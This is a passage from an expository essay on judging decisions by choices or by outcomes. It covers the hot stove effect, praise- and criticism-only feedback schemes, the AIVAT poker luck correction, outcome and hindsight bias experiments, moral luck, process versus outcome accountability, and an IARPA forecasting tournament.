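Averaging works only if people keep making the choice. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) studied what happens when they stop. They called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners keep choosing what they think is good, which shows them if they have overrated it, but avoid what they think is bad and so never find out if they have underrated it.

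Suppose an agent's old method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one succeeds 60% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this. It tries the new method and drops it for good as soon as failures outnumber successes. Four in ten such agents will drop the better method after the first attempt, and two thirds will drop it eventually. If the new method succeeded only 40% of the time, all of them would eventually drop it.

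If agents wait until failures outnumber successes by five, only 13% of them abandon the better method. But when the new method is the worse one, they persist with it for 25 attempts on average instead of 5, and lose 2.5 successes instead of 0.5. Denrell and March found the same trade-off in their models, where slower learners were less likely to abandon promising alternatives but also stayed longer with bad ones.

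The effect can make people look as if they dislike risk even when they don't. Suppose one valley yields 5 rabbits every week, and another yields either 12 or none with equal probability, for an average of 6. A hunter can't underrate the first valley, but one who gives up on a valley after an empty week has a 50% chance of leaving the second, better valley after a single visit. Denrell and March argue that this kind of ordinary learning can produce the resistance to risky and new things that people often attribute to character or culture.

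Denrell's later paper shows that the bias remains even when people keep choosing an option that disappointed them, but less often, because the smaller sample corrects less of the error. Overseers can make the same mistake about people. A manager who stops giving important work to someone after an early failure will not see the successes that might have followed. Denrell has used the same mechanism to explain discrimination and bias towards one's own group.

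Choice-based feedback can keep an agent from abandoning a new method after one failure. The overseer can tell the agent that the method was worth trying and ask for ten more attempts. The overseer needs some reason to think the method was worth trying, but the reason can be weak, because ten attempts often take little effort.

### Praise-only and criticism-only schemes

Whether an agent tries again also depends on the feedback it gets for a success. An overseer who points out failures and says nothing about successes is in effect scoring a failure −1 and a success 0. Attempting a task with a 60% chance of success then has an expected score of −0.4, while doing nothing scores 0, so an agent that cares only about the feedback won't attempt the task.

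| Feedback for success / failure | 60% task | 50% task | 20% task | Agent attempts a task if its chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism only: 0 / −1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.8 | never high enough, short of certainty |
| Both: +1 / −1 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | above 50% |
| Praise only: +1 / 0 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 | above zero |

The first and last rows differ only by a constant of 1. The tasks rank in the same order under all three schemes, so an agent that has to pick one will always pick the 60% task. But an agent that may decline will attempt nothing under the first scheme and anything under the last, including long shots the overseer would rather it left alone.

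In general, if praise is worth *a* and criticism costs *b*, the agent attempts a task when its chance of success is above

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

The overseer should match this to what successes and failures are worth, as the two-to-one scheme did for the club bet.

The constant affects decisions only because an agent that does nothing doesn't receive it. A flat monthly wage that everyone receives, busy or idle, raises every value in the table equally and changes no decision. An overseer who prefers to use only criticism can therefore criticize idleness too. If doing nothing is scored −0.45, the agent will take on the 60% task, worth −0.4, and still decline the 50% task, worth −0.5.

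People may give criticism more weight than praise. Washington University in St. Louis' *When it comes to rewards and punishments, which is more effective* describes an experiment in which 88 students judged whether they had heard more clicks, or seen more flashes, on the left or the right. Losses influenced their behaviour two to three times as much as gains. If an agent feels criticism twice as strongly as praise, the 60% task under the balanced scheme is worth 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, and the agent declines it. But the students had to choose a side every time, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have stopped trying.

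An experiment in *Opposing effects of reward and punishment on human vigor* comes closer to a criticism-only scheme. Participants started with £5 and could only lose money, by responding wrongly or too slowly. The threat of a larger loss on a trial made them respond faster, but they slowed down as their losses accumulated.

Studies of skill learning don't clearly favour reward or punishment. In *The effects of reward and punishment*, 48 people practised bouncing a ping-pong ball over three days. On the first day, the punishment group averaged 13.9 bounces and the reward group 9.0. By the third day, the reward group averaged 32.1, the punishment group 23.0, and a group with neither 19.8. The reward group improved faster, but the overall difference between groups was not statistically significant. In *The impact of reward and punishment on skill learning*, both reward and punishment helped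 people learn a sequence of key presses early on, with no reliable difference between the two. All these participants had agreed to keep practising. The choice between −1/0 and +1/0 matters most when people can quit, as a writer who receives only criticism can.

### Subtracting luck

An overseer who understands the sources of luck well enough can remove some of it from each result. Suppose a poker player's position is worth 2 chips on average before the next card. A good card would raise its value to 8 and a bad card would lower it to −4, with equal probability. With the good card the player ends up winning 10, and with the bad one the player loses 5. The adjustment subtracts what the card contributed:

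good card: 10 − (8 − 2) = 4

bad card: −5 − (−4 − 2) = 1

The adjustment leaves the average at 2.5 but narrows the gap between the two results from 15 chips to 3. If the estimates of 8 and −4 had been badly wrong, the adjustment would have removed less of the noise, but the average would still have been 2.5 because the corrections cancel out across the possible cards.

An earlier method, MIVAT, makes this correction for cards. AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, removes two more kinds of luck. Good poker players randomize, so AIVAT corrects for which of the possible actions a player happened to take. It also averages over all the hands the player might have held, because opponents can't see the player's private cards and would have acted the same way whatever those cards were.

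Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Counting chips gave a standard deviation of 26.0 per hand. MIVAT reduced it to 21.3, and AIVAT reduced it to 8.1, which is 68% lower than counting chips. The number of hands an evaluator needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT reaches the same precision as counting chips with less than a tenth of the hands. These gains came from a crude model that could not distinguish most card situations. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that AIVAT worked even better with DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

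The adjustment can reverse the conclusion about how well a player played. Pluribus, a program that played six-player poker against professionals, finished one of its experiments with fewer chips than it started with. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that AIVAT nevertheless showed its play to be superhuman.

AIVAT needs a lot of information: the probability of every card, an estimate of what each position is worth, and the exact strategy of at least one player. A program's designers can state how often it would have raised or folded in a given position, but few people could do this for their own play. The estimates also work best when the players' strategies resemble the one used to produce them. In a toy version of poker, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players followed that strategy,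 and between 48% and 75% when one of them raised and called at random.

Overseers who use a model to estimate the values of positions should fix it before they see the outcomes. Kim and Sandholm showed why by adjusting those values after seeing the results of 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment. One set of values made every player look like a huge winner, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. For each player, some sets gave overwhelming statistical evidence that the player had won, and others that the same player had lost. Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands where the model was unsure, which cut the number of hands needed by up to 43%, though it may introduce some bias.

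Chess and backgammon players use a more direct method, in which a strong program calculates how much worse each move was than the best one available. A game with 40 moves yields 40 graded decisions instead of one result. In backgammon, the program can also measure the luck of each roll by comparing the position after the roll with the average over all 21 possible rolls. This is choice-based feedback from an overseer that plays better than the agent. Unlike AIVAT, this method ignores the actual result, so the program's mistakes don't average out. If the program underrates a strong move, it will mark that move as an error every time. It will also mark down a trap that is unsound against perfect play but works well against human opponents.

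Few overseers outside games have a model this good, but a rough measure of luck can still help. If the measure has a known average and a correlation of *ρ* with the outcome, subtracting the right multiple of it leaves 1 − *ρ*² of the variance. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the 153 outcomes to about 80, and a correlation of 0.9 would cut them to about 30. The agent must not be able to influence the measure. The overseer also shouldn't subtract anything the agent is supposed to respond to, such as the price of oil in the case of oil executives.

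## Experiments on how overseers judge choices and outcomes

A backgammon program can grade a move without considering how the game ended. People who review decisions usually know the outcome, and choice-based feedback works as intended only if they can set it aside. To test whether people can do this, psychologists and economists have shown them exactly what an agent chose, told them whether the agent was lucky, and checked whether the luck changed their judgement.

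### The surgery experiments

Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates a list of 15 medical decisions. In the first, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the operation succeeds. Another case is the same except that the man dies. The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them in the instructions to judge the decision and the thinking behind it.

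Survivors gain five years and those who die lose about ten, so on these figures the operation adds

0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.8 years

on average. The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Over all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand times. Each student saw both versions of every case, spaced well apart. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so this design probably understates the effect.

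In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their predictions and then repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect size *d* is the gap between the two versions' average ratings, measured in standard deviations.

| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | *d* | *d* in the original |
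|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The new effects are much larger, but the two columns of *d* are not strictly comparable because the original students saw both versions. After a failure, the average participant still thought the decision was correct, but less clearly so.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether people *should* take the outcome into account when evaluating the decision. In the original research, only eight students were asked this, and they said no. In the replication, the average answer in each group was between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 participants said that people definitely or probably should not consider the outcome, and they still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (*d* = 0.64, with a wide margin of error).

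So most participants rejected the decision analyst's standard rather than failing to meet it, or perhaps they took "the outcome" to include what the physician could expect to happen. An overseer who recruits ordinary reviewers to give choice-based feedback may first have to persuade them that they should judge the choice rather than the outcome, but the results from the 44 suggest that persuasion would not be enough.

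Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people thought better of a costly decision when it came before a success than when it came before a failure, even if the decision had not caused the outcome.

### Rewards for lucky investments

Rating an imaginary physician costs nothing, and people might be more careful with their own money. At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 67 students (the agents) each invested 100 points for another student (the owner). Points in a risky asset earned a 250% return with a probability of one third and were otherwise lost, while points in a safe asset kept their value. The owner saw how many points the agent had put at risk and could then reward the agent with up to 100 points from a separate payment. The pairs stayed together for five rounds, so owners had a reason to reward the level of risk they wanted and ignore whether the risky asset paid off.

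Owners who had to set the reward before the draw gave about 19 points on average. Those who set it afterwards gave 29 points after a success and 11 after a failure. After a success, they gave 0.46 points more for every extra point the agent had put at risk. After a failure, the amount at risk made no clear difference to the reward. An agent who expects to be paid like this has a reason to take more risk, whether or not the owner wants that.

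Overseers may still judge decisions by their outcomes after committing themselves to a standard in advance. In an experiment in Heidelberg, 162 owners said what share of the money each of five strategies, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", should put at risk, and then told their agents which strategy they wanted. Afterwards they messaged the agents to say how satisfied they were with the investment decision. Owners whose agents had departed from the request and got lucky were more satisfied than owners whose agents had followed it and got unlucky (1.1 against 0.6, with negative numbers meaning dissatisfaction).

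Neither surgery experiment included people who never learned the outcome, so the results can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. An online experiment with 297 people, about a hypothetical financial adviser, did include such a group. Participants rated the decision and its result in two separate questions. The result still affected ratings of the decision, and success raised them more than failure lowered them. In this setting at least, outcome bias mostly meant giving undeserved credit for dumb luck, which was Otto's worry.

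### Hiding the outcome and using outside judges

An organisation could try to remove the bias by letting overseers avoid seeing the outcome until they have judged the decision, or by having someone with no stake in the result judge it. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tried both. In their experiment, an overseer wins $6 if a die lands on a winning number. The overseer starts with one winning number, and the agent can buy up to four more for the overseer at $0.50 each. Each purchase adds $1 to the overseer's average winnings, so their combined average earnings are highest when the agent buys all four. The overseer always sees how many the agent bought, and can then take up to $4 from the agent, paying $0.25 for each $1 taken.

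Overseers who also saw the roll took $0.67 less from the agent after a win than after a loss. Each number the agent had bought reduced the penalty by $0.36, so a lucky roll helped the agent nearly as much as two purchases. For other overseers, who had to decide before they saw the roll, each purchase reduced the penalty by $0.57. Hiding the outcome seems to have made overseers give more weight to effort, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (*p* = 0.08).

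A third group of overseers could choose whether to see the roll before deciding or only at the end of the round. About 90% looked early when it was free, and 30% did so even when it cost them $0.25. Having the choice did not make them fairer, since each purchase reduced the penalty by only $0.07, less than in either of the other groups. Overseers therefore can't be relied on to avoid learning the outcome, even when they could benefit from not knowing it, so an organisation that wants blind reviews will have to impose them.

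Agents understood the bias better than overseers did. When agents controlled whether the overseer saw the roll, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% of agents were willing to pay to reveal a win. Revealing a win reduced the penalty, but hiding a loss did little to reduce it, probably because overseers who saw nothing assumed the agent had lost.

Outside judges were also biased. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the die roll and had to pay their own money to penalise an agent. They took $0.28 less from the agent after a win, and $0.20 less for each number the agent purchased. Disappointment at losing can't explain the smaller penalties after a win, and neither can a wish to catch up with a richer agent, since the judges had less money than the agent whatever the roll.

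Some of the bias comes from misjudging the agent's character. Another 100 people saw one round and guessed how many numbers the agent bought on average over all 13 rounds, with a $1 prize for a close guess. They guessed 0.16 higher after a win, although a die roll gives no information about the person who bought the numbers. Each number they saw the agent buy raised the guess by 0.46. A win therefore affected people's opinion of the agent about as much as a third of a purchase did, but it affected the outside judges' penalties as much as 1.4 purchases did. If judges base penalties on their opinion of the agent, the mistake about character accounts for only about a quarter of the bias.

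### Does it help to show the shock?

Biased overseers need not do much harm if agents keep working as hard as before. Two nearly identical experiments disagree about whether they do.

*Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks* (Rubin and Sheremeta, 2015) reports the first of these experiments, in which an overseer offered a wage and named the effort they wanted, from 0 to 14. The agent kept the wage whatever happened and chose an effort *e*, which cost the agent *e*²/2. The overseer earned 10 per unit of output and could then raise or lower the agent's pay by up to 50, paying a tenth of the amount to do so. An effort of 10 adds the most to joint earnings. In one version, output equalled effort. In the other two, output equalled effort plus a random shock between −2 and 2. The overseer saw only the output in one of these two versions, and also saw the effort and the shock in the other.

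Agents' average effort was 6.40 with no shock and 4.69 with a shock, whether or not the overseer could see the shock. An overseer who judges effort should behave the same with a visible shock as with none. Seeing the agent's choice solves the problem in Holmström's model, but it made no difference here.

*Is reciprocity really outcome-based?* (Davis, Kerschbamer and Oexl, 2017) repeated the experiment in Innsbruck. Both teams of researchers used 72 students per version, in nine groups of eight, and re-matched them within their group over ten rounds. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were alike.

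| Comparison of joint earnings | Rubin and Sheremeta | Davis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen shock against no shock | Lower (*p* = 0.05) | Lower (*p* = 0.05) |
| Visible shock against no shock | Lower (*p* = 0.01) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.96) |
| Visible shock against unseen shock | No clear difference (*p* = 0.31) | Higher (*p* = 0.04) |

Both teams found that unseen luck makes the pair worse off, but only Davis and colleagues found that showing it to the overseer helps.

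Rubin and Sheremeta's main explanation is that overseers reward outcomes, so effort earns the agent less when luck is involved. They add that luck makes it riskier to be the first to offer generous wages or hard work, and that agents may work less because they fear an undeserved penalty.

Davis and colleagues analyzed both datasets and found that overseers treated agents in much the same way. When agents did less than the overseer had asked for, Rubin and Sheremeta's overseers took away 11 points on average after a bad shock and 3 after a good one. In Innsbruck, overseers took away 7 after a bad shock and added 2 after a good one. Luck therefore made a difference of 8 points in Rubin and Sheremeta's experiment and 9 in Innsbruck. In Innsbruck, whether the agent had done what was asked mattered more, by over 20 points.

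Davis and colleagues found that the two experiments differed in the first round with a visible shock. Overseers in the original experiment penalized 33% of the agents who did at least as much as the overseer asked, compared with 7% in Innsbruck. Davis and colleagues suggest that these early penalties convinced the original agents that working hard would not protect them. Those agents then worked less, so they never found out that overseers would usually have treated them fairly. This is another example of the hot stove effect, with agents underrating their overseers.

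The explanation is plausible, but Davis and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. It depends on one round with at most 36 pairs in each experiment, and the difference between 33% and 7% could be chance (*p* = 0.08). Some of the disagreement between the experiments could also be chance, because each version had only nine groups. In each experiment, a modest amount of outcome bias remained when the overseer could see everything. Showing overseers the luck can restore effort, but whether it does may depend on how they behave in the first few rounds.

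### Rewarding the worse of two lotteries

In the experiments described so far, the bias made rewards noisier and effort less worthwhile, but good choices still earned more than bad ones. *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) tested whether the bias can make a bad choice earn more than a good one. An agent picks one of two lotteries for an overseer, who sees the choice and what both lotteries paid, then decides whether the agent gets a bonus.

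Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, gives the payoffs for a later version of the experiment. In this pair, each of the three columns is equally likely:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better lottery** | £19.98 | £10.76 | £1.54 | £10.76 |
| **Worse lottery** | £1.09 | £19.53 | £10.31 | £10.31 |

The better lottery's highest, middle and lowest prizes are each 45p more than the worse lottery's, so anyone who prefers more money should choose it. But the worse lottery pays more in two draws out of three. An overseer who gives the bonus whenever the agent's lottery paid more will reward the better choice a third of the time and the worse choice two thirds of the time.

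An overseer doesn't have to be that extreme. In Loewenfeld's model, the overseer puts a weight *λ* on how the two lotteries actually turned out and 1 − *λ* on how good they were beforehand. For an overseer who values lotteries by their average payoff, the better choice earns the bonus in draws 2 and 3 only if

−£8.77 × *λ* + £0.45 × (1 − *λ*) ≥ 0

which requires *λ* to be below about 0.05. A weight of 5% on hindsight is therefore enough to make the worse choice pay better. The threshold is so low because the lotteries are nearly equally good, which also means that the overseer loses only 45p on average from the wrong choice. Another pair in the same plan has a better lottery worth £5.23 more on average, and there *λ* would have to exceed 0.89.

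In the 2024 experiment, overseers tended to reward whichever choice had turned out better, which gave agents an incentive to pick the worse lottery. Most agents expected this, but only the more strategically sophisticated ones tended to act on it, so the bias distorted choices less than it distorted rewards.

Loewenfeld's estimates also suggest that overseers were either completely biased or not biased at all, and that bias was more common among the less cognitively sophisticated. A completely biased overseer would reward the worse choice even in the £5.23 case. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an organisation could gain more from choosing its reviewers carefully than from asking all of them to be a little fairer. Loewenfeld has registered a larger online experiment, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (2025), planned for 880 people, but the registration showed no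 results as of February 2026.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

In the club bet with disputed odds, the loss was fair evidence. How much an outcome should count depends on what the overseer already knows about the choice. Suppose 5% of patients die after a careful decision to operate and 15% die after a careless one. If an overseer knows nothing else and starts from even odds, a death should raise their estimate of the chance that the decision was careless to 75%. If they have read the file and are already 95% sure the decision was careful, a death should raise that estimate from 5% to only 14%. If they are certain how the surgeon decided, a death should not change their estimate.

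To demonstrate a bias, an experiment has to put people in the position of the last overseer. The surgery experiments come close by stating the odds, and Baron and Hershey report that participants understood they had all the relevant information. But participants could still have suspected that the physician knew something more about the patient. In the replication, the outcome changed ratings of the physician's decision by 1.36 points and ratings of the patient's decision by 0.86. We would expect this difference if some participants assumed that physicians have inside knowledge, but there are other possible reasons for blaming professionals more.

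The bias also appears in the experiments with money, even when overseers know how much an agent invested, how many winning numbers the agent bought or how hard the agent worked. They can't learn anything more about that choice from a random draw, so hidden information can't be the whole explanation.

People may judge choices by their outcomes because doing so is useful in more familiar situations. In Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini's *Why Blame?* (2013), an agent chose between a lottery and a safe asset for an overseer, who then divided money between the agent and a third person. Overseers blamed agents for how the lottery turned out, whichever option the agent had chosen. Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people behave as if the agent were an expert who could have found out which option would do better, as is the case in more familiar situations. Judging such experts by results makes sense,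 as the models of delegated expertise show. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest that people apply a useful rule where it doesn't apply.

Someone could also believe that an agent chose well and still think a penalty was right. Baron and Hershey point out that it can make sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, since it is usually hard to find out what they knew, and a fixed rule may set a clearer precedent even when it is easy to find out. The clearest evidence of error comes from the people who let a die roll influence their guess of an agent's average effort, because they had no rule to uphold and were reducing their own chance of a prize.

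### Hindsight bias

Even an overseer with no outcome bias can misjudge a choice because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more likely once you know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who knew what had happened gave that outcome a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked them to estimate what someone without that knowledge would have said.

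After a bad outcome, an overseer with outcome bias thinks less of the decision despite knowing that the risk was 8%, while one with hindsight bias comes to believe that the risk was obviously higher. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities in their cases so that they could measure outcome bias without hindsight bias. Real case files rarely state the odds as clearly, so both biases can combine to lower the overseer's rating of the decision.

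In the heart case, operating is the right decision, judged by years of life alone, as long as the risk of death is below one third:

(1 − *p*) × 5 − *p* × 10 > 0, so *p* < 1/3

If a reviewer reads the file after the man's death and decides that any competent physician would have put the risk at 40%, they will conclude that the operation was a mistake. Telling them to judge only the choice, not the outcome, won't help, because they believe they are already doing that.

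Hindsight bias therefore makes choice-based feedback partly outcome-based, even when no one intends it. Giving reviewers more evidence about the choice may not fix this. Fischhoff found that the outcome people had been told also affected which facts in the description they considered relevant, so a longer file gives a reviewer who knows the outcome more facts to interpret as warnings.

Keeping the outcome from the reviewer, as Annie Duke's poker group did, prevents both biases. When the reviewer can't avoid learning the outcome, such as a death in hospital, the agent can write down the estimated odds when making the decision. The reviewer can then check that estimate against the evidence, although agents who expect a review have a reason to skew it in their favor.

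### Moral luck and the case for punishing accidents

Many people think that results should affect blame. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named the problem this raises *moral luck* in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel describes a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. The driver has committed a fairly minor offence if the pavement is empty, but will be blamed far more if people are walking there and the car kills them, even though the driving was exactly the same. Most of us believe that the second driver is more to blame, but also that people aren't to blame for what they can't control. Nagel thought that neither belief was easy to give up.

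Williams discusses a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. We expect the driver to feel a kind of regret that a bystander wouldn't, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of a driver who quickly got over it.

The law also takes results into account. Brownback and Kuhn note that the minimum sentence in Oregon was 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder.

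On this view, some of the penalties experimenters call biased come from a moral belief that people would defend if asked, as most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants did. But moral luck concerns how much someone is to blame, whereas Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the physician's thinking. A person can agree with Nagel about the driver without believing that the patient's death made the physician's reasoning worse.

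The psychologist Fiery Cushman has proposed that punishing accidents is useful because it may teach people to take care. Someone who causes harm by accident usually didn't intend it, so a penalty gives them a reason to change only if it is for the harm itself rather than for bad intentions. Penalizing harm also works when the overseer can't tell whether it was really an accident.

In an experiment published in 2009, Cushman and colleagues found that people readily punish accidents. One player divided $10 with another by rolling one of three dice. One die usually produced a selfish split, one an even split and one a generous split, but any of them could produce all three. The second player saw which die the first had chosen and how it landed, and could then add to the first player's earnings or reduce them. Both the choice of die and the roll affected the response. Players who chose the die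 that usually gave an even split were treated worse if it happened to give a selfish one.

These results fit Cushman's argument but don't establish it. The second player could see which die the first player chose, and the first player couldn't roll it more carefully, so penalizing the roll couldn't teach anything that responding to the choice wouldn't. If people punish accidents out of a habit they acquired because it usually teaches care, they were applying that habit where care made no difference.

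Brownback and Kuhn's data allow a more direct test, because overseers sometimes punished agents who could have done more and sometimes those who had already done everything possible. Each $1 of penalty led agents who had bought fewer than four winning numbers to buy 0.12 more in the next round, but led agents who had bought all four to buy 0.19 fewer. Agents met a new overseer at random each round, so these differences probably reflect the penalties rather than the kind of agent who received them.

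The teaching argument is therefore strongest when agents can nearly always take more care and the overseer can't see how much they took. An overseer who really blames people for bad results also has less of a commitment problem. When some agents are already doing all they can, the overseer has to judge agents' choices to identify them before penalising a bad result.

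## Experiments on how agents decide when they expect to be judged

Agents who had bought every winning number and were still penalized bought fewer in the next round. People can also change how they decide because they know someone will later praise or penalize them. Psychologists study this by telling people in advance what they will have to answer for.

People under *process accountability* expect to justify how they reached a decision, while people under *outcome accountability* expect to answer for the result, however they reached it. In other words, the first group expects choice-based feedback and the second expects outcome-based feedback. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on the two kinds of accountability, Sluga notes that experimenters usually create process accountability by telling participants that they will have to explain their reasoning in writing or in an interview. To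 create outcome accountability, some experimenters ask participants to justify their results, while others only evaluate the results.

### The early case for process accountability

People who have put money into a failing project often put in more. Suppose finishing a project would cost another $1 million and has a 20% chance of bringing in $3 million. Finishing it would lose the firm $400,000 on average. But if the boss punishes managers for failed projects, a manager who stops now is certain to be punished, while one who carries on has a 20% chance of avoiding punishment. A manager who had to justify the decision itself would need to explain why the firm should spend $1 million to get back $600,000 on average.

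Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared several ways of making people respond to evidence that a project was failing. The three most effective were judging people on their decision process rather than the outcome, making bad results less threatening, and setting a minimum target, with a change of policy if the project missed it. Participants who had to answer for their process put less additional money into the failing project than those who had to answer for the outcome.

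Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported in 1996 that process accountability also improved probability judgments. Participants judged other people's attitudes, and those who expected to explain their reasoning were more accurate than those who expected to answer for results. They were also better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which doesn't tell the batter how to do it. They also suggested that outcome accountability harms judgment by causing stress. But the only experiment Sluga knows of that measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

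The benefits of expecting to be judged depend on what people know about their audience and when they learn that they must justify themselves. In one of Philip Tetlock's experiments, people took positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew their audience's views moved towards them, like the advisers in the model of yes-men, while those who didn't know showed more complex thinking in their private notes. In another of his experiments, expecting to justify a judgment stopped people from giving too much weight to the first evidence they saw, but only if they were told before seeing any evidence. People who find out after committing to a position tend to spend their effort defending it.

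Process accountability also seems to suit some tasks better than others. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people learned to predict a result from several clues, such as a phone's popularity from its colour and shape. If being red adds 20 points to a phone's popularity and being round adds 10, people can work out each effect separately and add the two. But if buyers like red phones when they are round and blue phones when they are square, neither colour nor shape predicts popularity by itself, so people may do better by remembering similar phones they have seen.

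In the tasks where the clues' effects simply added up, people who had to answer for their process consistently made better judgments than those who had to answer for outcomes. They had no advantage in the tasks where the clues interacted. De Langhe and colleagues argue that process accountability helps people analyse clues one by one but doesn't help them compare a case with ones they remember. Many experienced professionals probably rely on such comparisons, as when a doctor recognizes a disease because it resembles an earlier case.

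### Failed and partial replications

If explaining a judgment pushes people towards explicit rules, it could harm judgments that rely on memory. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested this with 144 people. Participants used the legs, antennae, wings and spots of imaginary bugs to judge how toxic each bug was. The effects of these features on toxicity were multiplied, not added. Participants made 250 practice judgments and learned the right answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 of these judgments, chosen at random, well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

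Having to explain did not make participants less accurate or more likely to use rules. The accuracy results were about five times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. Explaining also failed to help in a second experiment with an additive task, although de Langhe and colleagues' results suggest it should have. One possible reason is that Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone in the bug experiment for accuracy, so they were testing whether explanations improve on outcome-based pay. De Langhe and colleagues instead compared process accountability with outcome accountability.

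Sluga repeated de Langhe and colleagues' additive task and found an effect in the same direction but about half as large, with much weaker statistical support. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce Simonson and Staw's finding about failing projects, which failed. The replicators first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with more people and a stronger form of accountability. Neither kind of accountability had any effect in either experiment. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) also reports two experiments in which neither kind changed how strongly people avoided losses.

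Sluga's review finds that most published comparisons favour process accountability, but almost none have been independently replicated. The few attempts to replicate them suggest that the benefits are smaller than they first seemed.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) gives two more reasons to doubt that the early results apply to organizations. First, experimenters rarely told process-accountable participants what counted as a good process, so participants had to think of reasons that would satisfy almost anyone. But employees usually know which procedures their bosses approve of and can follow them. Second, the experimenters may have shown process-accountable participants more respect. They often told these participants that someone would interview them about their thinking, while some outcome-accountable participants just received a bonus for good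 results. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from people feeling that the experimenter valued their views.

Having to justify a decision can also draw people towards whatever is easiest to justify. In the *decoy effect*, people become more likely to choose an option when a clearly worse version of it is added. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which process accountability led people into this error. Markman and Tetlock found that people under process accountability reacted more strongly to near misses, putting less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into those that had nearly succeeded. Reacting this way is sensible if a near miss is evidence about the odds, but not if the odds are already known.

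Outcome accountability leads to the opposite mistake. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a rule that the experimenters had given them. They take this as a sign that outcome accountability can make people look for something better than the established procedure. Looking only helps if there is something better to find. If a rule for a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time and nothing beats it, someone who departs from it at random in three cases out of ten will be right

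0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, study both dangers, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. According to Sluga, outcome accountability leads to better performance when the overseer holds people to a specific standard that is wrong for the task.

### A forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with a known best method. A forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, tested the two kinds of accountability from August 2014 to June 2015. It used questions that nobody knew how to answer reliably, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of the year. One of the competing research teams enrolled 1,850 people, who could forecast on up to 137 questions and update their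 forecasts at any time.

The researchers gave forecasters 90 minutes of training in good practice, including how to find comparable past events and review their own mistakes. They randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Half of the process score came from measures of activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. For the other half, about 11 trained forecasters rated each explanation without seeing the forecast or knowing who made it.

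The researchers measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors for every possible answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% on a question with two answers scores 0.5. They also counted how often readers of a forecaster's explanation then changed their own forecasts.

| Forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
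|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

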